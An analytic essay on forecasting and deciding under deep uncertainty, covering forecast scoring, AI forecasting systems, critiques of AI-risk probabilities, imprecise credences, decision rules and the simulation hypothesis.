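There is little direct evidence about long-range accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance about five years out. In a later study of his, forecasts of slow-moving variables in world politics over 25 years had a Brier score of 0.07. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

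A score of 0.07 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the events happened. If they happened 7.5 percent of the time, someone who knew only that rate and gave it as the forecast for every question would also score 0.07. Forecasters who do well on borders and alliances over 25 years may have learned mainly that such things seldom change, which is less helpful for forecasting AI because AI changes quickly.

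### Early indicators

People who want an answer before 2100 can look for earlier events that should happen if one view is right. *Hurdles of using forecasting* recommends asking several overlapping questions about a vague idea such as human-level AI, so that the result does not depend on one definition. One well-known indicator has already appeared. Yudkowsky writes that people had for three decades named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He argues that the methods behind such a proof should make AI good at anything people can test, including the work of improving AI.

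How much the proof should change a forecast depends on how probable each competing view made it. Suppose one person expects AI to automate AI research soon and gave the proof a 30 percent chance of coming by the end of 2026, while another expects slow progress and gave it 3 percent. The proof favours the first person's view by 10 to 1. Now suppose two people both expect fast progress, but only one thinks the resulting systems would escape human control. They would have given the proof the same probability, so it is not evidence for either view over the other.

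Warnings are also hard to score because people may act on them. If a forecast of disaster leads governments to act and the disaster does not come, the forecast looks wrong. Forecasters could instead give the probability of disaster if nobody acts, but that forecast cannot be scored once someone acts.

### Conditional questions

That last forecast answers a conditional question, which asks how likely one thing is if another happens. If the condition fails, the question is void. Governments can use such questions to compare the likely results of different policies, but the answers are easy to misread.

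Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that AI systems turn out to be hard to control. If they are hard to control, there is an 80 percent chance that lawmakers require developers to obtain licences and a 60 percent chance of a serious accident. If they are not, the chances are 40 percent for licences and 10 percent for an accident. Suppose also that licences have no effect on accidents. A perfect forecaster would still give a 39 percent chance of an accident if lawmakers require licences and 19 percent if they do not. Licences look dangerous because lawmakers are more likely to require them when AI is hard to control, which also makes accidents more likely.

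According to Alexander, one way around this is to ask separately about each combination of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, too many for human forecasters but not for AI. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing the method in *Freeciv*, a version of the strategy game *Civilization*. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like, so they can see that decision's effect directly. Nobody can do this with a real law, and a method that works in the game may not work for real policies.

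### Scoring by agreement

Another substitute is to ask people to predict other forecasters' answers and reward those who come closest. These predictions can be scored within weeks, even for a question about 2100. The economist John Maynard Keynes illustrated the weakness of such schemes with a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers find prettiest. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 20 percent, but expects the group's median to be 3 percent, expects to score best by answering 3 percent. In the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which is an error about other people's views rather than about AI.

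LEAP used a related method for one of its most widely read results. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI up to 2030, and asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match for what had happened by the end of 2030. These predictions can be scored even if people still disagree about which description fits. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. The first version of the report by Murphy and colleagues presented this as "a 23% chance" of rapid progress, although the experts had predicted the share of the panel that would choose that description.

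The two can differ a great deal. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance. If it happens, she expects 80 percent of the panel to choose that description, and if it does not, she expects 10 percent to. Her average expectation is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

which is her best answer if the organisers score her by squared error. If they score her by the plain difference between forecast and result, her best answer is 10 percent, because that is the result she expects four times out of five. Neither number is her probability of rapid progress.

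The institute corrected the report after critics pointed out the mistake, but the correction cannot fix the answers. The question came with more than three pages of description, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. Some respondents probably gave a probability and others a share of votes, so nobody can tell what the 23 percent measures. The problem affects one question out of 18, but that question came closest to covering how fast AI will advance overall.

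### What AI forecasters can do

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. A typical system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines estimates from several language models into one probability. The best systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election or whether two countries will go to war within a year.

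*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the latest contest between ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the AI team scored -20 in the second quarter of 2025, -1.25 in spring 2026 and -0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really better, but four of the professionals beat every individual AI system.

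The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. The institute could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters on its own benchmark. That comparison is weaker because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. Hatch objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that they and the current AI systems have answered none of the same questions. Hatch works for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

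Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the market's current price, so a system could do well just by repeating it. Dominus (2026) checked all 527 entrants in August. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The best AI system and the superforecasters' median both came close.

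There is much less evidence about harder kinds of question. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025, and a new test is under way. No study has measured how well AI systems predict the effects of a policy. For long-range questions, people can so far only compare forecasters with one another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two AI systems how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. They answered 7 and 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent. All three would score well under a rule that rewards agreement, but they may have relied on the same published research and could all be wrong.

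A second opinion from AI systems would be most useful here on AI progress, but their record so far is poor. According to Alexander, the leading AI forecasters have underestimated AI, as have the leading human forecasters, and both gave the 5 percent forecast for a Millennium problem. Until AI forecasters do better on such questions, their agreement with human forecasters should add little to anyone's confidence.

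## Whether to put a number on such questions

Nobody can yet measure how accurate a probability of AI catastrophe is, and agreement among forecasters is only weak evidence that they are right. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude that governments should not act on such numbers, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and a forecaster's number alone does not provide one. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting as research or as a help to companies.

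### Induction, deduction and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. One is induction, which relies on how often similar events have happened. Car insurers work this way, and using a different set of past drivers might change their estimates by 20 percent. For human extinction from AI, forecasters have looked at animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. This is an extreme case of the reference class problem, because we can't tell from any of these events whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

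Deduction starts from a theory of how the event would come about. Astronomers combine it with induction to estimate the risk from very large asteroids, which nobody has seen hit the Earth. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a theory of technology and politics that would support a similar calculation for AI. Models such as Cotra's rely on shakier assumptions about the brain, and they estimate when AI will arrive rather than whether people will lose control of it.

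That leaves the forecasters' own judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. In their written explanations, the forecasters mostly speculated about how a disaster might unfold, without any quantitative model.

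Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we could not use a good track record to decide whom to trust, because errors about rare events barely affect overall scores. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If events of every probability are equally common, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show, using the Brier score, that the other forecaster is better.

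This is a good reason to check rare events separately. If a forecaster gives 300 unrelated events a 1 percent chance each, and 1 percent is right, there is a 5 percent chance that none of them will happen. A few hundred questions can therefore identify someone who says 1 percent when the truth is one in a million. The harder problem is that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor would not be persuaded by someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year, and they consider extinction from AI just as remote from anything forecasters have practised on.

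They also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules might also raise the numbers, because they reward an unsure forecaster for reporting the mean of the probabilities she considers possible. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 10 percent, the mean is 3.4 percent and the median is 0.1 percent. The worry about selection is reasonable, but the mean is her probability of the event, so reporting it is not a bias.

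### What the numbers are for

Defenders of forecasting reply that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that numbers make disagreements visible. An example from Narayanan and Kapoor supports this. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower, roughly 1 in 7,000. They tell the story to show how badly people interpret probabilities, but if Khan had given only the label, nobody would have noticed the disagreement.

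Numbers can also expose contradictions in one person's views. A sceptic might put the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million. She might also see a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and say that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. The probability of an attack followed by a catastrophe would then be 1% × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times her estimate of the total risk. She has to change at least one of the three numbers. If she had said "very unlikely" each time, nobody could have shown that her estimates conflict.

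Forecasters who give numbers also leave a record. In December 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus collectively gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45 percent by 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. But readers can use such a record to judge AI forecasters only on questions that resolve, such as whether the warning signs they named appeared, and not on the probabilities they gave for catastrophe.

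Another reply is that if these probability estimates are unreliable, that also counts against confidently dismissing the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a judgement about probability, and it has no better comparison class or theory behind it. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This political principle is defensible and could justify leaving AI unrestricted while the risk is unknown, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

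They are right that a government should not act on a number alone. They also accept forecasts of benchmark scores and economic effects, which resolve often enough to show which forecasters are skilled. But anyone who refuses to give a number for catastrophe still has to judge how likely it is.

### Numbers for the simulation hypothesis

In 2003, Bostrom divided his credence roughly evenly between three alternatives, giving about a third to the possibility that we live in a simulation. Tierney (2007), in *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy’s Couch*, quotes him as giving 20 percent and calling it a gut feeling, "nothing more than that". He now declines to name a figure, partly to avoid false precision. He also says that people who accept his argument often find one of the three alternatives obviously true but disagree about which one, and he thinks many of them are overconfident.

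Chalmers put the chance that we live in a simulation at "at least 25 percent or so" in *Reality+*, though he told Philosophy Now that he would not call the hypothesis likely. Schwitzgebel (2024) puts it between 0.1 and 1 percent. A fall from a third to 20 percent halves the odds (a likelihood ratio of 1/2), which is a small change compared with the difference between Chalmers's odds and Schwitzgebel's, a factor of at least 33.

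Assigning probabilities can help locate a disagreement even when nobody can derive them from data, as an exchange between Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith shows. Chalmers argued that Godfrey-Smith should give at least 10 percent to each of two claims, that conscious simulated people are possible and that unsimulated people will create many of them. If the claims are independent, that leaves at least a 1 percent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) accepts 10 percent for the first claim. But he puts the chance that anyone would create such people in huge numbers, with all their everyday experiences, far below 1 percent, so his total is far below 0.1 percent. Research on consciousness alone could not close the gap, because even if it convinced him that simulated people can be conscious, his total would stay below 1 percent.

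Godfrey-Smith also thinks 25 percent is high enough to change some decisions, such as whether to donate to protect places you are sure you will never visit. If someone gives that figure but would act the same way at 0.1 percent, we learn little from the figure.

### Giving a range

Another way to avoid false precision is to give a range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard illustration in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one marble and can bet on its colour.

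| The bet wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities justifies both choices, because if red is more probable than blue, "red or yellow" must be more probable than "blue or yellow". A person with an imprecise credence can explain that both times she chose the bet with the known chance. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest instead that people act as if someone might have rigged the bet, as they might well suspect outside a laboratory.

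The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares an imprecise credence to a committee. Each member holds a precise probability, and the person's belief is the whole set. When evidence arrives, every member applies Bayes' rule. For example, an AI forecaster whose range for catastrophe is 1 to 10 percent might see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of catastrophe. Updating the lowest and highest members gives her a new range of 4.8 to 36 percent.

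The philosopher James Joyce argues that imprecision is the proper response to unspecific evidence, even for a perfect reasoner. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects this conclusion but gives an example that makes it appealing. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It seems absurd to insist that the next item has exactly a 54 percent chance of being toothpaste.

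An imprecise credence also represents indecision, which differs from indifference. If you are indifferent between two bets, an extra dollar on one makes you prefer it, but if you are undecided because you have little idea how likely either is to pay, you may remain undecided even with the extra dollar.

### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that imprecise credences permit foolish choices. Suppose you give a claim H a probability range of 10 to 80 percent. Someone offers you Bet A and, immediately afterwards, Bet B. You know in advance that both offers are coming and that you will learn nothing about H in between.

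| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain if H is 10% likely | Expected gain if H is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Your committee disagrees about each bet. If that means you may turn either one down, then you may turn down both and give up a certain $5. Nobody with a single probability would do that, because Bet A is worth taking whenever H is less than 60 percent likely, and Bet B whenever H is more than 40 percent likely.

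Betting according to the midpoint of your range, 45 percent, would avoid the problem, but the range would then make no difference to your choices. You would value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and it is as strange for toothpaste and a jellyfish to determine an exact price as it is for them to determine an exact probability.

The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person may turn down both bets. Chandler argues that Elga's principle is too strong, and that at least one version of imprecise credence satisfies a slightly weaker principle. According to *Ambiguity Coherence and Performance* (2025), many philosophers and economists still think the drawbacks of representing this kind of ignorance outweigh the benefits.

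Elga's argument works well against someone who considers each bet in isolation. Someone who plans ahead can see that taking both bets is better than taking neither, whichever probability in her range she uses. But if she has already turned down Bet A, her plan gives her a reason to take Bet B that she would not otherwise have, even though turning down Bet A doesn't change what Bet B pays. None of this matters much for reporting a belief, because a forecaster can publish a range to show how little her evidence settles and still use one number when she has to bet.

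### Ranges that evidence cannot move

A range can also be too wide to learn from. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses the view that your committee should include every set of probabilities compatible with your evidence. If you know nothing about simulators, it might include every credence in the simulation hypothesis between 0 and 1. Suppose you then find evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favor of the hypothesis. A member who started at one in a million rises to about one in a thousand, and one who started at one in a billion rises to about one in a million. Every member's credence rises, but the committee still covers everything between 0 and 1.

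Leaving out the extremes solves this. A range of 1 to 99 percent would become 91 to 99.999 percent after the same evidence. But the 1 percent is as hard to justify as any other prior. Chalmers's 25 percent and Schwitzgebel's lower figure of 0.1 percent give a usable range, though it reflects two philosophers' opinions rather than what the evidence allows.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

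A range can show doubt about the inputs to an argument and still leave out the chance that the whole argument is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include it. If a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the overall probability is

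P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not-A) P(not-A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The last term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so if the catastrophe happened, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the argument.

One in a thousand is a modest allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. The theory or the model may also be flawed. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left a reaction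 out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, when they had expected at most 8.

In 1999 physicists put the chance that a collider at Brookhaven would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw: the physicists had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion, but it depended on further arguments that could also be wrong.

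The formula requires a probability for the case in which the argument fails. Alexander explains in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* that if you find a flaw, you move back towards what you would have believed without the argument. If a model gives a candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning and you find a bug in it, you return to about 50 percent. A one in a billion chance of winning a lottery with a billion tickets needs no correction, because you would have given that figure anyway.

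### A simulation argument and an AI forecast

The same correction applies to Vazza's argument that we almost certainly do not live in a simulation. A reader might take it to mean that the chance is one in a billion. Say she would otherwise give the hypothesis 20 percent, and sees a 10 percent chance that the argument fails. It might fail because, as Bostrom objects, simulators need not compute everything in full detail. Her credence should be

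0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 0.2 = about 2 percent

If Bostrom's objection convinces her to raise the chance of failure to 90 percent, the result is 18 percent. Both results depend almost entirely on how much she trusts Vazza's assumptions, so his enormous energy figures hardly affect them.

Arguments for near-certainty should also be weighted by the chance that they are sound. Thomas's inequality can give odds of 10,000 to 1 that we are simulated. Someone who gives Thomas's argument an even chance of being sound, and who would otherwise put the probability that we are simulated at 1 percent, should end up at about 50 percent.

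A sceptic who gives each of Carlsmith's six steps to an AI takeover by 2070 a 10 percent chance gets an overall probability of one in a million. If she also sees a 5 percent chance that the method is flawed, perhaps because the list omits some routes to a takeover, and would put the probability at 2 percent in that case, her corrected figure is 0.1 percent, a thousand times higher. The same correction lowers Carlsmith's original 5.1 percent only to 4.9 percent. Doubt about the method can therefore greatly raise a very low forecast while hardly changing a moderate one.

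Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can estimate its own chance of being wrong, so such corrections are always guesses. The 5 and 2 percent are guesses, but a sceptic who leaves them out is in effect guessing that her method cannot fail. People could also misuse the formula to make anything look risky. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They reply that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

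### What a careful report contains

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and think policymakers should ignore surveys that give only researchers' combined answers. A careful report would also state separately the best single estimate, the range, and the chance that the reasoning is wrong. The table gives two invented examples.

| | AI takeover | Simulation |
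|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Humanity permanently loses control to AI systems by 2070 | Our whole world, including our brains, runs on a computer |
| Best single number | 5% | 1% |
| Range, and what it covers | 1 to 10%, from varying the estimate for each step | 0.1 to 25%, from published credences |
| Main assumptions | The six steps cover most routes to a takeover | Simulated people can be conscious, and somebody wants to create many of them |
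| Credence if the argument fails | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| What would change it | An AI system evades its developers' control for a month (likelihood ratio of 2) | Engineers simulate a human brain that behaves normally (ratio above 1, size unknown) |

If the AI system in the table escaped control for a month, the forecaster would have to raise her estimate from 5 percent to 9.5 percent or explain why not. The simulation report makes a weaker commitment, because it gives only the direction in which its author's credence would move.

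Most of the table is useful even without any numbers. Bostrom, for example, names discoveries that would raise or lower his credence in the simulation hypothesis but doesn't state that credence.

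## How to decide when the probabilities are unsettled

A government that receives a forecast of a 1 to 10 percent chance of an AI takeover still has to choose a policy, even if it chooses to do nothing. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, which require different amounts of information about probabilities. People who agree on all the facts can arrive at different policies if they use different rules.

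### One table, three answers

Suppose a government has three options. It can wait for more evidence about AI. It can spend money on resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm), for example by securing the computers of hospitals and power grids. Or it can restrict who may build the most powerful systems. The table gives each option an invented score in each of three possible futures, followed by the results of three decision rules.

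| Policy | Slow progress | Fast and benign | Fast and dangerous | Expected value | Lowest expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 30 | 100 | −120 | **43** | −23 | 120 |
| Build resilience | 20 | 85 | −50 | 39 | −1.5 | **50** |
| Restrict | 15 | 25 | 0 | 17.5 | **10** | 75 |

The usual rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected value. If the government assigns probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent to the three futures, waiting has the highest expected value, at 43 (0.5 × 30 + 0.4 × 100 − 0.1 × 120).

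The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a more cautious rule in 1989 for people with imprecise credences. You calculate a policy's expected value under every set of probabilities in your range, and judge the policy by the lowest result:

V(policy) = min E_p(score), over every p in the range

Suppose the government keeps the chance of slow progress at 50 percent but thinks the chance of the dangerous future could be anywhere from 2 to 40 percent. Every policy does worst at 40 percent, where restriction scores 10 and the others score less than zero, so a rule that picks the policy with the highest worst-case score picks restriction. The same rule explains the popular choices in Ellsberg's urn, because each time people prefer the bet with the higher minimum chance of winning.

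Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, uses no probabilities. A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score available in that future, and the rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Waiting has a regret of 120 in the dangerous future, because it scores −120 and restriction scores 0. Restriction has a regret of 75 in the benign future. The largest regret for resilience is 50, so resilience is the choice under this rule.

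If the probability of slow progress is held at 50 percent, waiting has the highest expected value when the probability of the dangerous future is below about 15 percent, resilience when it is between 15 and 30 percent, and restriction when it is higher. The government's estimate of 10 percent is close enough to 15 that a modest error would change the policy. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is just as sensitive to the top of the range. It would select resilience if the range stopped at 25 percent instead of 40, so people who disagree about the right probability would still have to settle which probabilities are too extreme to include.

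Minimax regret avoids that dispute, but adding an option that nobody wants can change which option it selects. Suppose an official adds a worldwide ban on AI research, which scores −20, −60 and 40 in the three futures. The ban has a regret of 160 in the benign future, so the government will not choose it. But it raises the best score in the dangerous future from 0 to 40, which raises the regret for resilience there from 50 to 90. The largest regret for restriction is still 75, so the rule now selects restriction.

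All three rules also depend on the scores. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that policymakers are unsure whether some policies would help or harm. They add that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of limiting people's freedom for reasons they could reasonably reject. This objection is stronger than their one about probabilities, because it still applies when we stop using probabilities.

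### Looking for the conditions in which a policy fails

Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for cases of deep uncertainty. Analysts start with candidate policies and look for the conditions in which each one would fail, rather than following the usual approach of agreeing on probabilities first and then looking for the best policy.

The analysts first ask the people involved what they want to achieve, which policies they could adopt and what they are unsure about. They then build a computer model and run every policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. A search program looks for the simplest description of the futures in which a policy misses its goals. The analysts revise the policy to deal with those futures and run the model again. They stop when the decision-makers are willing to accept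 the remaining weaknesses.

An invented example shows how this could work for AI. A government plans to wait for a warning sign and then pass a law restricting dangerous systems. The warning could come 0 to 36 months before the danger, and passing the law could take 6 to 30 months. The analysts try evenly spaced combinations of these numbers and find that the plan fails in half of them, whenever passing the law takes longer than the warning allows. The government therefore decides to pass the law now, with restrictions that take effect only three months after an agreed warning sign appears. This version fails only when the warning comes less than three months before the danger, which happens in about 8 percent of the combinations. The analysts might next examine false alarms, which would trigger unnecessary restrictions.

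Lempert, Popper and Bankes reached a similar kind of policy in their 2003 study of economic growth and pollution over the coming century. The policy set environmental targets but relaxed them if they proved too expensive. Water agencies in the American West have since applied the method to planning for climate change, using established models of rivers and reservoirs. Nobody has a model of AI and politics that is nearly as good. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask for robust AI policies, meaning ones that would do no harm if their main assumptions turned out to be wrong, but they identify these policies by argument rather than by running a model.

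A common objection is that analysts bring priors back in when they choose which futures to test. If they had allowed for warnings up to 72 months ahead, the original plan would have failed in a quarter of the combinations instead of half. Defenders of the method reply that these shares are not probabilities, and that the useful result is the condition under which the plan fails. This is partly right, because a government can compare the time it takes to pass laws with the warning it expects. But to decide how much to spend on avoiding the failure, it still needs some idea of how likely short warnings are. The search also cannot find a weakness that appears only in futures the analysts never considered.

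### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Maximizing expected value can lead to absurd choices when someone imagines large enough stakes. In a problem that Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, a stranger asks you for £10 and promises to use secret powers to save a quadrillion lives. If you think there is a one in a trillion chance that this is true, the expected benefit is 1,000 lives, so you should apparently pay. If you lower your estimate, the stranger can easily make up for it by promising to save more lives.

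One remedy is to cap how much any outcome can be worth, so that the stranger can no longer make up for a tiny probability with a bigger promise. However, a person whose values are capped must care less and less about additional lives as she approaches the cap. If the universe already contained enough happy people, she would hardly care whether another billion lived or died.

People could instead ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. This fits how most of us live, but it fails when small risks add up. Suppose a factory's smoke gives each of 100 million people a one in two million chance of dying. Someone who ignored each person's risk would ignore an expected 50 deaths. Treating the smoke as a single risk avoids this, but the result depends on how one groups the risks.

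Hanson suggested lowering the prior in proportion to the number of lives at stake, because very few people can ever decide the fate of a quadrillion others. This resembles MacAskill's argument about the hinge of history and has a similar drawback. The prior would be so low that even if the stranger opened a door in the sky and showed you the quadrillion people, you would still have to consider it a trick.

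The problem arises in AI policy when people count everyone who might ever live. If extinction would prevent a trillion trillion future lives, reducing its probability by one in a trillion saves a trillion lives in expectation, so almost any argument that a policy might do this is enough to rank it above everything else. But someone who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction can justify concern by counting only the eight billion people alive today, because the expected loss is 400 million lives.

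### When the sign is unknown

Even someone who ignores tiny probabilities may not know whether an action does more good than harm in the long run. Helping a stranger across the road changes when he gets home, which may affect which children he has, and one of their descendants might become a tyrant. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that cases like this need not worry us, because *not* helping is just as likely to produce a tyrant, so the two possibilities cancel out. She called this simple cluelessness.

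Greaves was more concerned about complex cluelessness, in which we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and cannot weigh them against each other. For example, a campaign to slow AI development could give researchers time to make systems safer, but it could also move development to less careful companies or countries. Suppose a campaigner thinks it could lower the risk of catastrophe by as much as three percentage points or raise it by as much as two. Some of the probabilities she considers reasonable would favor the campaign, and others would count against it. The extra jobs or research papers it produces would not settle the matter, because a change of even one percentage point in the risk of catastrophe matters far more.

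Mogensen argued in 2021 that this problem extends to ordinary charity. Donors who want to do the most good usually choose a charity that distributes malaria nets over one that grants wishes to sick children. But saving lives also affects population, economic growth and politics for centuries. If a donor's credences about these effects are imprecise enough, she may have no grounds for saying the nets are better overall.

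Anthony DiGiovanni raised a further difficulty in 2025, which he calls unawareness. People have not thought of many possible consequences of their actions, and they understand others only vaguely. When chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930, nobody could have assigned a probability to the chemicals damaging the ozone layer, because nobody had thought of it. A range of probabilities over known outcomes leaves out such possibilities. DiGiovanni concludes that people who want to count all consequences impartially often have no basis for calling one action better than another.

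Decision-makers could assume that the unknown consequences cancel out, but this relies on the indifference principle, which can give different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. They could act on their best guess, but this ignores how arbitrary the guess is. Or they could set aside the effects they are clueless about and act on the rest. A donor who did this would choose the malaria nets, since she has good evidence that they save children now. But she would no longer be trying to do what is best overall, and her choice could depend on how she groups the effects before setting some aside.

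Another popular answer is to build up knowledge and keep options open. This is sensible when someone can say which later decision the knowledge would improve. It does not fully solve the problem, because knowledge and options have long-run effects too, and other people may use them badly.

### How to live if you might be simulated

Hanson applies expected value to the simulation hypothesis in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001). He argues that your decisions should reflect a weighted average over the worlds you might live in, so even a modest chance of being simulated should affect what you do. He guesses at the simulators' motives from the reasons people make simulations now, and expects most historical simulations will be for entertainment.

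Hanson's main example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated so that one person from the future can attend. The simulation might last a single night and include only the people in the building. If you were a guest and knew this, you would have no reason to save for retirement or send money to Ethiopia, because neither your old age nor Ethiopia would exist in the simulation. You would want the visitor to enjoy the evening, since the simulation might end if they got bored. Hanson concludes that people who might be simulated should, other things being equal, live more for today and care less about others. He also thinks they should try to be entertaining and keep famous people interested in them, since a famous person might be a visitor.

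In the mailing-list exchange *Re: How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the programmer Hal Finney counted 21 "if"s in Hanson's essay and objected that such speculation depends on the simulators' motives. Hanson replies in the essay that you don't need to know which simulation you are in if most of the possibilities call for the same behavior, but it is doubtful that they do. He also suggests that simulators might reward people who live praiseworthy lives, which would be a reason to care about others more.

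The advice is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose you have a 20 percent credence that you are simulated, and you think half of such simulations would end before you retire. You then have an extra 10 percent chance of never using your savings, which might justify saving slightly less, but not spending everything this year. At a credence of 1 percent, the extra chance is 0.5 percent, which is smaller than many ordinary uncertainties about retirement.

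Bostrom argued in his 2003 paper that the practical consequences are not radical, because ordinary observation remains our best guide to what will happen in our world, even if it is simulated. As a possible exception, he suggested that if no civilization can be sure it is unsimulated, each has an extra reason to behave ethically, because simulators might reward or punish its conduct. But this again depends on what the simulators consider ethical. He is right for most decisions, since neither he nor Hanson has evidence about simulators that would outweigh what we know about pensions and poverty.

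### Greene's case against testing

The philosopher Preston Greene thinks the possibility that we are simulated matters a great deal for one decision, which is whether to test it. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018), he argues that physicists should not yet run such tests, for instance by looking for a grid in the cosmic rays. He compares this to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette, since you learn little if nothing happens and you die getting your answer if the gun fires.

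Greene expects that many simulators would be researchers studying how history could have gone differently. To find out what caused the First World War, for example, they would run a very large number of simulations with small changes. If the people in one simulation discovered that they were simulated and changed their behaviour, the researchers could no longer use it to learn about real history. They might then shut it down, as programmers today usually stop a faulty program rather than repair it while it runs.

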